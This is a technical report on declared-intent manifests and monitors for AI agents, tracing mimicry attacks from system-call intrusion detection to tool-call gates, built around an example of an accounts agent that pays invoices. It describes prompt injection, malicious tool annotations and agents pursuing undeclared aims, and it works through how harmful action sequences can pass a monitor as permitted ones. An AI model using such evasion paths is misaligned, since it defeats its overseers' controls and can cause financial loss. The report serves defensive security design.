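# Declared-intent manifests and mimicry-style evasion by AI agents

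## What a declared-intent manifest is and what it is meant to stop

A declared-intent manifest is a machine-checkable statement, fixed before an AI agent starts work, of which actions the agent may take during one task, on which targets and within which limits. A monitor, a program placed between the agent and the systems it acts on, compares each action with the manifest and either lets it through or holds it back. This approach is vulnerable to mimicry, in which an adversary achieves a harmful result through behaviour that the monitor accepts as permitted.

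### Agents, calls and injected instructions

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools when a goal requires them. In the agents this report covers, a large language model does the planning. The model itself only produces text. To move money or open a file, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, command or outside service. Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. In the Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it takes, and the model chooses tools based on the context and the user's prompts. The standard also recommends that a human be able to refuse a call.

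System calls happen at a lower level than tool calls. A program makes a system call whenever it asks the operating system to open a file or a network connection. The two levels carry different information. When an agent pays a bill, a monitor at the tool level shows a payee and an amount, while a monitor at the operating-system level shows a program connecting to the bank's server. Some products use both levels. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission rules run inside the agent's own process before a tool starts, whereas the operating-system kernel enforces a sandbox around shell commands and everything they launch. The kernel's limit holds whatever the command does, but the kernel has much less information about what the action means to the user.

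Agents need monitoring even when the model is well behaved, because they read text written by strangers. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) explains indirect prompt injection as an attack that exploits the unclear boundary between instructions and data. An adversary puts instructions into an email, document or webpage, and they replace or alter the agent's original task. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language-model judge rated an average of 19.6% of attack runs as compromised across the models tested. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) showed that an agent can follow the injected instruction, return to the user's task and leave no trace in its final answer, which is a good reason to check an agent's actions as well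 as its answers.

### The parts of a manifest

Take an accounts agent at a small company. It reads invoices, looks up suppliers in a ledger and pays listed suppliers up to €500 each, which here means up to €500 in any one payment. Its manifest could look like this:

| Part | Accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Actions | Read an invoice, look up a supplier, make a payment |
| Targets | The invoice mailbox, the supplier ledger, bank accounts recorded in the ledger |
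| Argument limits | At most €500 per payment |
| Order | Payment only after the agent has read an invoice and found its supplier in the ledger |
| Duration | Valid until the end of the working day |

Much of this is older than AI agents. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gave software a structured way to request narrow permissions. Its example of a credit transfer names the action, the location of the payment service, the amount (€123.50) and the creditor's account. A request object that lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so a developer who wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

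The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is a closer match to the accounts agent's manifest. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. A mandate can restrict the payees, the amount, the payment instrument and the dates. The sample in the specification allows one merchant and at most $200, and expires an hour after issue. AP2 also has a separate budget constraint, which the accounts agent's manifest lacks. The constraint is needed because a cap on each payment does not cap the total, and enforcing it means keeping a running sum of what the agent has spent.

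*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical version as part of a conceptual design for an operating system built around agents. A user authorizes a specific task, such as summarizing a project's results, but the operating system gives the agent general powers to read files, open connections and start other programs. Each power is neutral alone, but they can be combined to do almost anything. The AgenticOS manifest therefore lists readable inputs, output targets, network domains and permitted tools. It also sets rules on which data may flow to which output and specifies where a human must confirm. If the manifest does not declare a capability, the agent's runtime contains no interface for calling it.

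Published work covers the order of actions in less detail than the other parts of a manifest. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an "intent certificate" with fields for allowed kinds of action, resources, effects, confidence and expiry, but none for sequence. Instead, the server controls sequence by issuing certificates one after another. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate covers only searching and showing. The server issues the second, for deletion, once the user has picked a record. Order also matters for detecting failures. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, distinguishes runs that go wrong because an action breaks a rule from those that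 go wrong because an expected control never happened. The two need different detection logic, since a monitor that only looks for forbidden actions would miss a payment made without the expected ledger lookup.

Users, developers and models can all write manifests, and it matters a good deal which of them does.

### One check, from declaration to decision

Suppose the owner asks the accounts agent to pay the week's invoices. In Zhu and Wang's design a server derives the declaration from that request alone, and not from anything the agent reads later. The server ties it to the user, the session and a hash of the request, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere, and hides the tools that the task does not need. The agent now reads an invoice for €320, finds the supplier in the ledger and proposes a payment. Before anything moves, the monitor compares the proposal with the manifest. Zhu and Wang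 write the core of the comparison as

Consistent = (Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺) ∧ (Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅) ∧ *B*_R(*x*) ∧ *B*_E(*ê*)

Here *t* is the tool, *x* is its arguments, *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the allowed and denied classes of action, *B*_R and *B*_E are the limits on resources and effects, and *ê* is an upper estimate of what the call could do. The monitor has to use an estimate because it decides before the call runs. If the tool does more than estimated, the monitor has approved something other than what happens. For the €320 invoice, payment is an allowed action, the account is in the ledger and the amount is under the limit. The monitor also confirms that the reading and the lookup came first and that the manifest has not expired, so it allows the payment.

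An action outside the limits gets a refusal or a request for clarification, and cases between those and approval go to a human. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts proposed tool calls into execute, ask and refuse. Its reviewers choose "ask" when an action could be reasonable but something prevents the agent from going ahead alone: a missing safety-critical detail, an unclear chain of authority, an irreversible high-impact step, or several objects that all fit the description. An invoice would qualify if the ledger lists two branches of the same supplier and the invoice does not identify the branch. Deployed products use a simpler version. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the user's rules in the order deny, ask, allow and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a more specific permission.

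Requests for approval take time and attention, and one of the adversaries Zhu and Wang consider exploits this by flooding reviewers with plausible requests until they approve out of fatigue. Their end-to-end runs with real models give a sense of how much reviewers might have to check. No unsafe action completed, but the gate accepted actions beyond the user's request at rates between 9% and 27%, all as drafts awaiting review. A further step removed these drafts but substantially reduced usefulness.

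Suppose the accounts agent receives an invoice with hidden text telling it to send €450 to a new bank account, and the model follows the instruction. The monitor blocks the payment because the account is not in the ledger. It does not have to recognize the text as an attack, or even see it. Manifests are designed for this case and handle it well.

A listed supplier then sends an invoice for €480 for work it never did. The agent reads the invoice, finds the supplier and pays. The run passes every test and nothing has malfunctioned, but the company loses €480. Mimicry is possible only when the monitor permits some runs that harm the company, as it does here.

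### Who controls the declaration

"The adversary" can mean at least three different parties, and a manifest does not give the same protection against each.

When the content is hostile but the agent is honest, the attacker controls only the invoice. Copty and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's general purpose and tools but cannot alter its configuration or protections. This assumption is fair, and it makes defense harder, because someone who knows the agent's purpose can often guess what it will let through. Still, the attacker has to keep the harm within limits that someone else chose. The defender loses this advantage if text from the invoice can influence the manifest, which is why Zhu and Wang treat attachments, webpages, tool outputs and even the agent's long-term memory as untrusted channels that cannot authorize anything.

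A malicious tool with an honest-looking description is harder to catch. The user's request and the agent are both honest, but the agent's declaration relies on terms the attacker supplied. Tools in the Model Context Protocol can carry annotations, such as a label saying that a tool only reads data. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that a malicious server could put the read-only label on a destructive tool, and that the specification tells client software to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. If the accounts agent's lookup tool also changed the bank details it looked up, a monitor that relied on the description would record a permitted lookup, followed by a permitted payment to an account in the ledger. Zhu and Wang list an attacker who exploits a gap between a tool's declared and actual effects, but their design does not promise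 to handle dishonest adapters (the code that connects a tool to the gateway).

The agent itself may pursue a forbidden aim, and if it also writes the manifest, it can declare whatever that aim requires. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that claims to do data analysis while its code scans the network or searches for credentials. Their security assumptions have manifests coming from a trusted management plane, yet their discussion of this problem has the agent submitting its own. These are consistent only if someone reviews the submission, and then much depends on the reviewer. An agent that has no part in writing the manifest is more constrained, though it still reads every invoice, knows the ledger and chooses which permitted action to take next.

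There is little direct evidence on this last adversary. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a design that gives the planning model no tools. Before each step, the planner must log a goal and a word-for-word quotation from the user, and a smaller, trusted model decides what the user authorized and writes the tool call. On 96 system-administration requests, many of them ambiguous, unauthorized actions occurred in 10 runs, the same number as when the small model reviewed the planner's bare commands and never saw a stated goal. Ambiguity was the likely cause, since the planner picked the wrong object and the trusted model could not inspect the environment to check. The tests used only cooperative models, and the paper leaves open whether the design is any safer against a planner that tries to mislead it.

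### Permission and purpose

The term "declared intent" can be misleading, because a manifest records what an agent may do, not why it does it. In payments, Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud systems and regulators need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A signed mandate can show all of that. For the €480 invoice, it would show an authorized payment that stayed within bounds, even though the money was lost.

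Copty and colleagues try to include the agent's purpose in the check. They build a profile of the agent's mission, tasks, tools, data and prohibitions from its organization's policies, its role and its developer's configuration. Let *C* equal 1 when an action *a*, in its context *h*, is consistent with the profile, and 0 otherwise. Intent drift occurs when *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, profile) = 0 for at least one step *t*. An injected instruction that the agent ignores is therefore not drift, but a permitted tool call can be if it serves a purpose outside the agent's role. The result depends mostly on the context *h*, because a €480 payment for a job looks the same whether or not anybody did the job.

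Nobody can compute *C* exactly, so Copty and colleagues approximate it with a language model. They ran the monitor on more than 10,000 recorded runs of agents in AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, where 2,480 attacks had succeeded. With the profile, the monitor scored a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time, against 84.3% for a monitor given only the run. At a fixed threshold it caught 93.3% of the successful attacks, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. We can probably infer little from these numbers about an ordinary accounts department. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the false-alarm figure mostly reflects failed attacks.

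Zhao and colleagues use "intent drift" differently, for a mismatch between the manifest an agent submits and the objective it pursues. They concede that no analysis can rule this out for arbitrary code, since predicting what a program will do is undecidable in general, and that AgenticOS "does not claim to fully 'understand' the true intent" of an agent. They aim to make it hard for an agent to act on undeclared intent in the outside world. This is useful, but it doesn't stop an agent whose undeclared aim needs only declared effects. For such cases, they fall back on data-flow rules, monitoring and human confirmation, which is required for actions such as transfers of funds. Under AgenticOS, somebody at the company would therefore probably have to approve the €480 payment. That person would see a listed supplier and an amount under the limit, but would have to find out some other way whether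 the work was done.

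## When harmful behaviour fits inside permitted behaviour

The accounts agent lost €480 because its manifest allows at least one run that harms the company. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned this kind of observation into a test that a defender can carry out before any attack. They studied Linux system-call monitors, but the test needs only a list of possible actions.

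Let Σ be the set of actions that the monitor can tell apart. The permitted set P contains every sequence of these actions that the monitor lets through, and the harmful set H contains every sequence that achieves the adversary's goal, in any variant. Wagner and Soto call the two sets A and M. Mimicry is possible if and only if

P ∩ H ≠ ∅

By definition, harmful behaviour fits inside permitted behaviour when some sequence is both harmful and permitted. This definition is useful because a computer that has descriptions of both sets can check whether they overlap and, if they do, produce a sequence that is in both. A defender has to show that no such sequence exists, because an adversary needs only one.

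A manifest that permits nothing has no overlap with any set of harmful behaviours H, so an empty overlap is useful only if the agent can still do its job. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, complained that researchers had made detectors more resistant to mimicry in ways that caused more false alarms and missed other attacks.

### A monitor that learns sequences

The monitor in Wagner and Soto's experiment is based on *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996), which drew on immune systems to propose learning what a program normally does and treating everything else as foreign. The monitor records a program's system calls while nobody is attacking it, slides a short window along the record and stores the patterns it finds. In the version Wagner and Soto analyse, it accepts a new trace if every run of six consecutive calls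 also occurred in training.

With a window of three actions instead of six, training the accounts agent's monitor on "read, look up, pay, read, look up, pay" produces three runs: "read, look up, pay", "look up, pay, read" and "pay, read, look up". The monitor accepts any number of invoices that the agent handles in this order. It flags two payments in a row, because "look up, pay, pay" never occurred in training. It does not check the payee or the amount, because Forrest and colleagues left the arguments of calls out of their model to see how far the simplest version would go.

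Forrest and colleagues trained the monitor on sendmail, a mail program, with 112 artificial messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting database had only about 1,500 entries, each recording that one call may follow another at a certain distance. They estimated that it covered 0.00005% of the possible patterns of six calls. But about 180 different calls can form some 34 trillion such patterns, so the database still allowed roughly 17 million. The set of permitted behaviours (P) can therefore be a small share of what is possible and still easily overlap with the set of harmful ones (H).

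Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built the method into the Linux kernel as pH, short for process homeostasis. By default, pH uses a window of six calls. It stores pairs of calls and the distance between them instead of exact sequences, which makes P somewhat larger. It also slows a program down when it detects anomalous calls. If *m* of the last 128 calls were anomalous, the delay before the next call is proportional to 2ᵐ. Users will hardly notice the delay from a single anomalous call, but a cluster of them can stall a program until its network connection times out.

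### Searching for an overlap

P and H usually contain infinitely many sequences, so nobody can compare them item by item. Wagner and Soto instead represent each set as a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is labelled with an action. The automaton accepts a sequence if following the arrows for its actions in order, starting from the initial state, leads to a state marked as accepting.

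The sequence monitor fits this form because it needs only the previous five calls to check the sixth. Each state is a list of the last five calls. A call that completes a known run of six leads to the next list, and any other call leads to a permanent alarm state. All states except the alarm are accepting. The initial state is the list of the last five calls before the adversary gained control. If the monitor tolerates a few anomalies, the state also includes a count of them, which multiplies the number of states by a small constant. Many manifests have the same form because their rules depend on limited history, such as whether the agent has found the supplier yet.

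Describing H takes more judgement. Wagner and Soto began with one known attack and a set of rules for varying it without changing its effect. If a finite-state machine can express the rules, a finite automaton can recognize all the variants. Its state records how far the attack has progressed.

They then combine the two automata into a product automaton, whose states are pairs (*p*, *h*) with one state from each. An action leads from (*p*, *h*) to (*p*′, *h*′) if it leads from *p* to *p*′ in the first automaton and from *h* to *h*′ in the second. A pair is accepting if *p* and *h* both are. A sequence is therefore in P ∩ H exactly when it labels a path from the initial pair to an accepting pair. A depth-first search looks for such a path by following one path as far as it goes, then backing up to try the next, without exploring any pair twice.

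If the automata have *n* and *k* states, the product has at most *nk* pairs. When each action has at most one arrow out of each state, the search examines at most *nk*|Σ| arrows, where |Σ| is the number of actions, so it runs in polynomial time. Testing every sequence of length *L* separately would take |Σ|ᴸ tests. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, P had a few thousand states and H about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second.

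Checking whether the two sets overlap takes time polynomial in the size of their automata, which can be much larger than the text of a manifest. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Wagner and Soto note that one of the sets could also be context-free, so that recognizing it takes a stack, as matching function calls with their returns does. If both sets are context-free, no algorithm can decide in general whether they overlap.

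### Two searches against pH

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server over two days of large downloads. They picked a published attack on the server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it. Then they searched for a variant that pH would miss. There was none, because the attack relied on three system calls that no permitted path could reach. None of the harmful sequences they had written down was therefore permitted.

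The original attack opened an interactive session with full control of the machine, but an intruder could do similar damage without the three unreachable calls. Wagner and Soto therefore rebuilt H around a sequence with a similar effect, and this time the search found a sequence in the overlap. That sequence caused no anomalies, so no alarm threshold would have caught it. The exploration took a few hours once they had the software.

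They checked this sequence against the trained database using a stricter detector than pH, but never ran it as a working attack. They also tested only one attack, one server and one monitor. This shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, who invented the monitor, defended it in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008) by pointing out that, in practice, an attacker needs precise knowledge of what counts as normal on the target machine. For one printing program, only 29% of the system-call sequences learned at one site also appeared in the profile from another. But they conceded that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade almost any monitor that relies on system calls alone.

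The argument from diversity is weaker for manifests. Profiles differ between sites because usage does, but companies that buy the same accounting agent will probably start from the same manifest template. It seems safer to assume that the adversary has read the manifest. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system for monitoring agents that run shell commands, assumes an adversary with full knowledge of the policy.

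A defender who stopped after the first search would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the server. The search was correct, but H contained only one attack and its variants instead of every way of reaching the goal. To address this problem, *Automated Discovery of Mimicry Attacks* (Giffin, Jha and Miller, 2006) defines an attack by the harmful state it leaves the operating system in, and describes how each system call changes the security-relevant parts of the system's state. A model checker, a program that exhaustively explores a system's possible states, then looks for a permitted sequence of calls that ends in a harmful state.

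This method does not require anyone to supply an attack. The model checker took about two seconds or less to rediscover attacks that earlier researchers had constructed by hand, and at most 75 seconds to rule an attack out. But Giffin and colleagues wrote the operating system model by hand and did not prove that it matches a real operating system. If the model omits a relevant effect, a proof that no attack exists may be wrong.

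### The accounts agent as an automaton

Suppose the adversary wants money to reach an unlisted account, meaning one that was not in the ledger when the owner approved the manifest. To keep the automata small, we assume the ledger contains a single supplier, and we ignore the amounts.

| Set | State | Arrows out of the state |
|---|---|---|
| P | Waiting | Reading an invoice leads to "invoice read" |
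| P | Invoice read | Finding the supplier leads to "supplier found" |
| P | Supplier found | Paying the account in the ledger leads to "waiting" |
| H | Ledger intact | Paying an account outside the ledger leads to "money lost"; replacing the supplier's account with an unlisted one leads to "ledger altered" |
| H | Ledger altered | Paying any account leads to "money lost" |
| H | Money lost | None |

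The monitor blocks any action that has no arrow in P. In H, an action with no arrow leaves the state unchanged. All three states of P are accepting because the agent may stop at any point. The only accepting state in H is "money lost".

The product has nine pairs. Under the original manifest, the search reaches three of them: waiting, invoice read and supplier found, each with the ledger intact. The manifest forbids both actions that lead out of "ledger intact", so the overlap is empty no matter how persuasive the hidden text in an invoice is.

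Now suppose the owner lets the agent edit a supplier's record, including its bank details, after finding it. This adds one arrow to P, from "supplier found" back to itself. The search now reaches seven pairs, and three of them include lost money. The shortest path to one of those three has four steps: the agent reads an invoice, finds the supplier, changes its account and pays. The monitor still enforces the rule that payments go only to accounts in the ledger, but the agent can now change which accounts the ledger contains.

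The owner could withdraw the new permission or insist on approving each edit. The manifest could instead refer to a copy of the ledger, fixed when the owner approves the manifest. The agent could then edit records, but it could not pay a changed account until the owner approved a new manifest. Any of these measures would make the overlap empty again, provided that only the agent can change the ledger. If a clerk or a dishonest lookup tool can also change it, the model is missing an arrow.

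The €480 invoice is harder to model. The agent's actions are the same whether or not the supplier did the work, so H cannot contain the fraudulent run without the honest one. If H includes this sequence of actions, the overlap includes ordinary payments too, and if H excludes it, the search misses the fraud. This distance between what a monitor observes and what an action means for the user is called the semantic gap. To close it here, the monitor would need something else to observe, such as a delivery note signed by a member of staff, rather than more states in the automaton.

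### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Ideally, P would contain every harmless run and no harmful ones. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that for some kinds of harm this is impossible. His result covers monitors that watch the steps of a single execution and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what the program would do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy that it can enforce has to meet three conditions:

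1. The policy judges each run separately: a set of runs complies if and only if every run in it passes.
2. If a partial run fails, then every continuation of it fails too.
3. If a run fails, then some finite initial part of it already fails.

Policies that meet all three are known technically as safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. One example is "no payment before a lookup". An agent violates this policy at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation.

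"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because no finite part of a run can establish a violation. However long the agent has delayed, it might still pay later. An adversary who wants the company to fall out with a supplier therefore only needs the agent to do nothing. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but Schneider shows that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either, because stopping the program does not stop the deadline from passing. The monitor can then report that the invoice is unpaid, but it is too late to prevent this.

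Rules about information flow fail the first condition, because whether a run reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have done if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to send messages after it reads a confidential file, but this also blocks some harmless messages. More generally, when the harmless runs do not form a safety property, a monitor can keep P ∩ H empty only by blocking some of them.

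*A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection* (Shu, Yao and Ryder, 2015) proves that a monitor with as much computing power as the running program could distinguish any two of the program's runs. Somebody would still have to specify which runs are normal, because more computing power does not determine which runs are harmful.

### From programs to agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to gates that check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. A gate that asks a fixed list of questions about each action, and always gets the right answers, can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can represent, except the trivial policy that no run satisfies. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also stop runs in which a confirmation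 would have followed. Some monitors of ordinary programs can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this gate must decide on each action as it comes.

Ray lists four features of agents that make the classical theory harder to apply. A monitor may misjudge whether an action breaks a rule, an action's effects may be irreversible, actions carry unlimited data, and untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes.

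How the agent is steered is in some ways the least troublesome issue for the overlap test. Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker has taken over the program, and Giffin and colleagues let the attacker issue any sequence of calls. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice has less control, because the instructions work only if the model follows them. If the overlap between harmful and permitted behaviour is empty for the stronger attacker, it is also empty for the weaker one. A non-empty overlap may overstate the danger from injected text, because it could include sequences that no text would get the model to carry out. The strong assumption is about right for an agent with a forbidden aim of its own, because the agent chooses every call.

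Learning P from past behaviour transfers less well to agents. Forrest and colleagues chose to monitor privileged system programs because, unlike users, these do a limited range of things and change little over time. Agents are more like users. *AgentGuardian* (2026) points out that they select and chain tools while they run, which traditional software does not do. A profile learned from such varied behaviour would probably either raise many false alarms or permit too much, which is a good reason to write a manifest for each task.

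Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, the larger set of everything a program's code allows. They wanted their monitor to flag actions that were legal but unusual. A manifest, however, defines only what is legal, so a monitor that relies on it will allow the accounts agent's first payment to a supplier dormant for six years, just as it allows the agent's weekly payment to the cleaners.

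A system-call monitor that ignores arguments has to distinguish only about 200 actions, but an agent's tool call can contain any amount, any payee or an entire email. Ray therefore adds memory for data and counters to the automaton. A daily cap for each payee, for example, needs one running total per payee. Because these totals only rise during the day, an algorithm can still analyse the policy with memory polynomial in the policy's size, although the running time may grow much faster. If a policy has two counters that can also go down and that its rules can compare with zero, no algorithm can always determine even whether the policy is trivial.

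A deeper difficulty is that nobody can fully write down H for an agent that communicates in free text, because the harm in a message depends on its meaning, its reader and facts that appear nowhere in the run. The number of possible messages is not the obstacle, since automata routinely handle infinite sets. Suppose the accounts agent may not edit the ledger but may email the clerk who does. A message that leads the clerk to enter a false account has the same effect as the forbidden edit, and no list of phrases would cover every message that could do this. Schneider described a simpler version of the problem, in which a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, even those buried deep in the system. Engineers can at least look for these in a program's code, whereas the effect of an email depends on the person who reads it.

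Designers can ask a language model to judge the text instead. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains any. For each rate of missed violations, the available information sets a minimum rate of false alarms that no combination of rules can beat. A low miss rate on ordinary traffic is also a weaker protection than having no overlap between harmful and permitted behaviour, since an adversary can look for messages that the judge misses. Ray finds that a guarantee calibrated on ordinary cases does not hold against an adversary who can even slightly alter what the judge sees.

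Sistla and colleagues use a monitor that runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, observes its system calls and commits the results only if the policy allows them, so it does not have to judge meaning. On two benchmarks of coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. They exclude two groups of runs from that scope. The first involves systems the monitor does not trace, such as databases, though it can detect and block these interactions at the boundary. The second consists of purely semantic attacks, which break no rule about files, networks or privileges. Sistla and colleagues say no formal guardrail could prevent these without making the agent less useful.

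## What system-call policies showed about tighter rules

Wagner and Soto found a harmful sequence that pH permits, partly because pH records the order of a program's system calls but not their arguments or origin. Between about 2001 and 2006, researchers tried to tighten these rules with longer histories, policies worked out from a program's code, information read from its memory, and the arguments of each call. Each of these can make the permitted set P smaller, but each has a drawback, usually longer running time or more false alarms, and still lets some harmful runs through.

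### Longer windows

The simplest change is to lengthen the monitor's window. Forrest's group settled on six calls by trial and error, because shorter windows missed one of their recorded attacks. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, explained the number using minimal foreign sequences. Such a sequence never occurs in the training data, although every shorter piece of it does.

Suppose during training the accounts agent sometimes emails a supplier straight after a payment, and sometimes edits a supplier's record straight after an email, but never does all three in a row. "Pay, email" and "email, edit" are both familiar, but "pay, email, edit" is a minimal foreign sequence of length three. A monitor with a window of two accepts it, but one with a window of three raises an alarm.

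Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data. They generated a training stream of a million symbols, inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into test streams, and tried every window length from two to fifteen. The monitor detected an inserted sequence exactly when the window was at least as long as the sequence. A different detector, which estimates each symbol's probability from the symbols before it, found every sequence at every window length because the shorter pieces, though not new, were rare in training. It would presumably lose this advantage against a sequence built from common pieces.

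Tan and Maxion then went back to the original recordings. In ten of eleven attack traces from the mail program sendmail, the shortest foreign sequence was two calls long. In the other it was six, so the famous figure of six came from a single recording. Another group had already found that a window of two worked as well as six on its own data. Tan and Maxion add that nobody had shown that the six-call sequence came from the attack, since it could have been a harmless sequence that training missed.

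A defender has to choose the window before the attack, but the right length depends on the foreign sequences that attacks produce, and normal data by definition contains none. Tan and Maxion write that the only drawback of an overlong window is that it uses more computing power. That is true for catching attacks, but a longer window also makes more harmless runs look new unless the training data grows with it. Whatever the length, P still contains every harmful sequence whose window-sized pieces all occurred in training.

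### Policies derived from a program's code

A learned monitor raises a false alarm when a program does something legitimate that training did not cover. In 2001 Wagner and Dean proposed skipping the training and deriving the policy from the program's source code. An analysis tool finds every place the program makes a system call and works out which calls can come next. The resulting automaton contains every path a correct run could take, so a correct run never raises an alarm.

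The automaton can also contain paths that no correct run could take. *Efficient Context-Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (Giffin, Jha and Miller, 2004) gives the example of a small program that opens a file, reads from it up to ten times in a loop, writes to it once and then reads once more. The loop and the final read both use the same function. A finite automaton has only one copy of this function, with arrows leading back to both places that use it. It therefore accepts a run that enters the function after the write and returns to the loop that precedes the write, and so accepts endless reading and writing. Wagner and Dean called these impossible paths. An intruder who has taken control of the program can make it follow one.

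The remedy is for the monitor to keep a stack, which lists the functions in progress and where each must return. But the monitor cannot tell from system calls alone which functions the program entered between them, so it has to track many possible stacks at once. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006) write in *Anomalous System Call Detection* that Wagner and Dean reported more than an hour of processing for one sendmail transaction. Wagner and Dean recommended a less precise policy because the precise ones were too slow.

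To compare policies, Wagner and Dean introduced the average branching factor. At each point in a run, count the system calls that the policy would accept next and that could do damage. Then take the average over the run:

*b* = (1/*T*) Σₜ |*N*ₜ ∩ *D*|

Here *T* is the number of points in the run, *N*ₜ is the set of calls the policy accepts next at point *t*, and *D* is the set of potentially harmful calls. An intruder has few choices when the value is low. For procmail, a mail-filtering program, Giffin and colleagues measured 14.2 with a finite automaton and 0.8 with a stack-based model. The value can fall below 1 because the policy accepts no harmful calls at many points.

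Giffin and colleagues made tracking the stack practical by rewriting the program to notify the monitor just before and after selected function calls. Each call site has its own label, so the monitor can follow the program's actual stack. An intruder can forge notices, but they must still match a valid path through the program. The researchers also capped the number of notices, and the monitor then ran about as fast as one without a stack. Their analysis also determined in advance many of the arguments that the program passes to system calls, and it found that at 32% to 64% of the call sites in their test programs, the operating system's reply affects what the program does next. A monitor that has seen the reply can rule out the branch that doesn't match it.

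The average branching factor is useful for gauging how much room a policy leaves, but it is a poor measure of safety. The accounts agent's original manifest accepts only one action at each step, in the order read, look up, pay. Only the payment can do damage, so the factor is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. Although that is lower than procmail's factor, the agent still pays the fraudulent €480 invoice.

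A policy derived from code also permits everything the program can do, including features that a particular site never uses. *Environment-Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, by Giffin, Dagon and colleagues (2005), narrows the policy each time the program starts, using its configuration files, command line and environment variables. If an administrator starts a mail server with forwarding switched off, the policy for that run can omit the calls that forwarding requires. This design is perhaps the closest in this line of research to a manifest written for one task. It only partly solved the problem. Shu and colleagues note that it correlated fewer than 20 branches per program, because finding every dependence between branches takes exponential time.

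### Reading the program's state

A monitor can get some of the same information without analysing the code, by inspecting the program's memory at each system call. The program counter shows which instruction made the call, and the return addresses on the stack show which functions are in progress. The monitor can then treat two calls to open a file as different actions if they come from different parts of the program, so an intruder can no longer use one in place of the other.

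Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) compared a range of such monitors in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*. They varied the information the monitor reads, the number of earlier steps it remembers, and whether a step is a single call or a group of calls that always occur together. They trained the monitors on four set-ups of web and file servers, using between four and nine million system calls for each. They then searched exhaustively for the shortest permitted sequence that would do one common kind of damage, adding a fully privileged account to the machine.

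On one version of the Apache web server, a monitor that read return addresses and remembered one step still permitted such a sequence, though it took at least 28 calls. When the monitor remembered two steps, no such sequence existed. A monitor that also remembered two steps but read only the program counter still permitted one, because it cannot distinguish situations that differ only in which functions are in progress. It merges their paths and so accepts a path that the program could never take.

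The improvement added little running time. Reading return addresses lengthened a test job, compiling the Linux kernel, from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or just under 6%. Gao and colleagues recommend reading return addresses, grouping calls and remembering two steps. But they assumed that training had covered all normal behaviour, so their comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates, where a stricter learned monitor is most likely to do worse. The search that found nothing for Apache also covered only one way of doing damage. Wagner and Soto's first search against pH found nothing either, but they succeeded after rewriting the harmful set. Later research, including further tests by Gao and colleagues, found that intruders can imitate program state as well as the order of calls, although they need to know more about the program and have more room for their own code.

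### Checking the arguments

None of these learned monitors can distinguish opening a temporary file from opening the password file if the same line of code does both. Mutz and colleagues built a monitor that instead ignores the order of calls and examines each call's arguments. For each program and kind of call, it learns how long the text arguments usually are, how evenly their characters are distributed, what structure they have, and whether certain values always come from a short list.

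The model of length shows how this works. Let μ be the average length in training and σ² the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of a length at least as far from the average as a new length *l* is at most

*p*(*l*) = σ²/(*l* − μ)²

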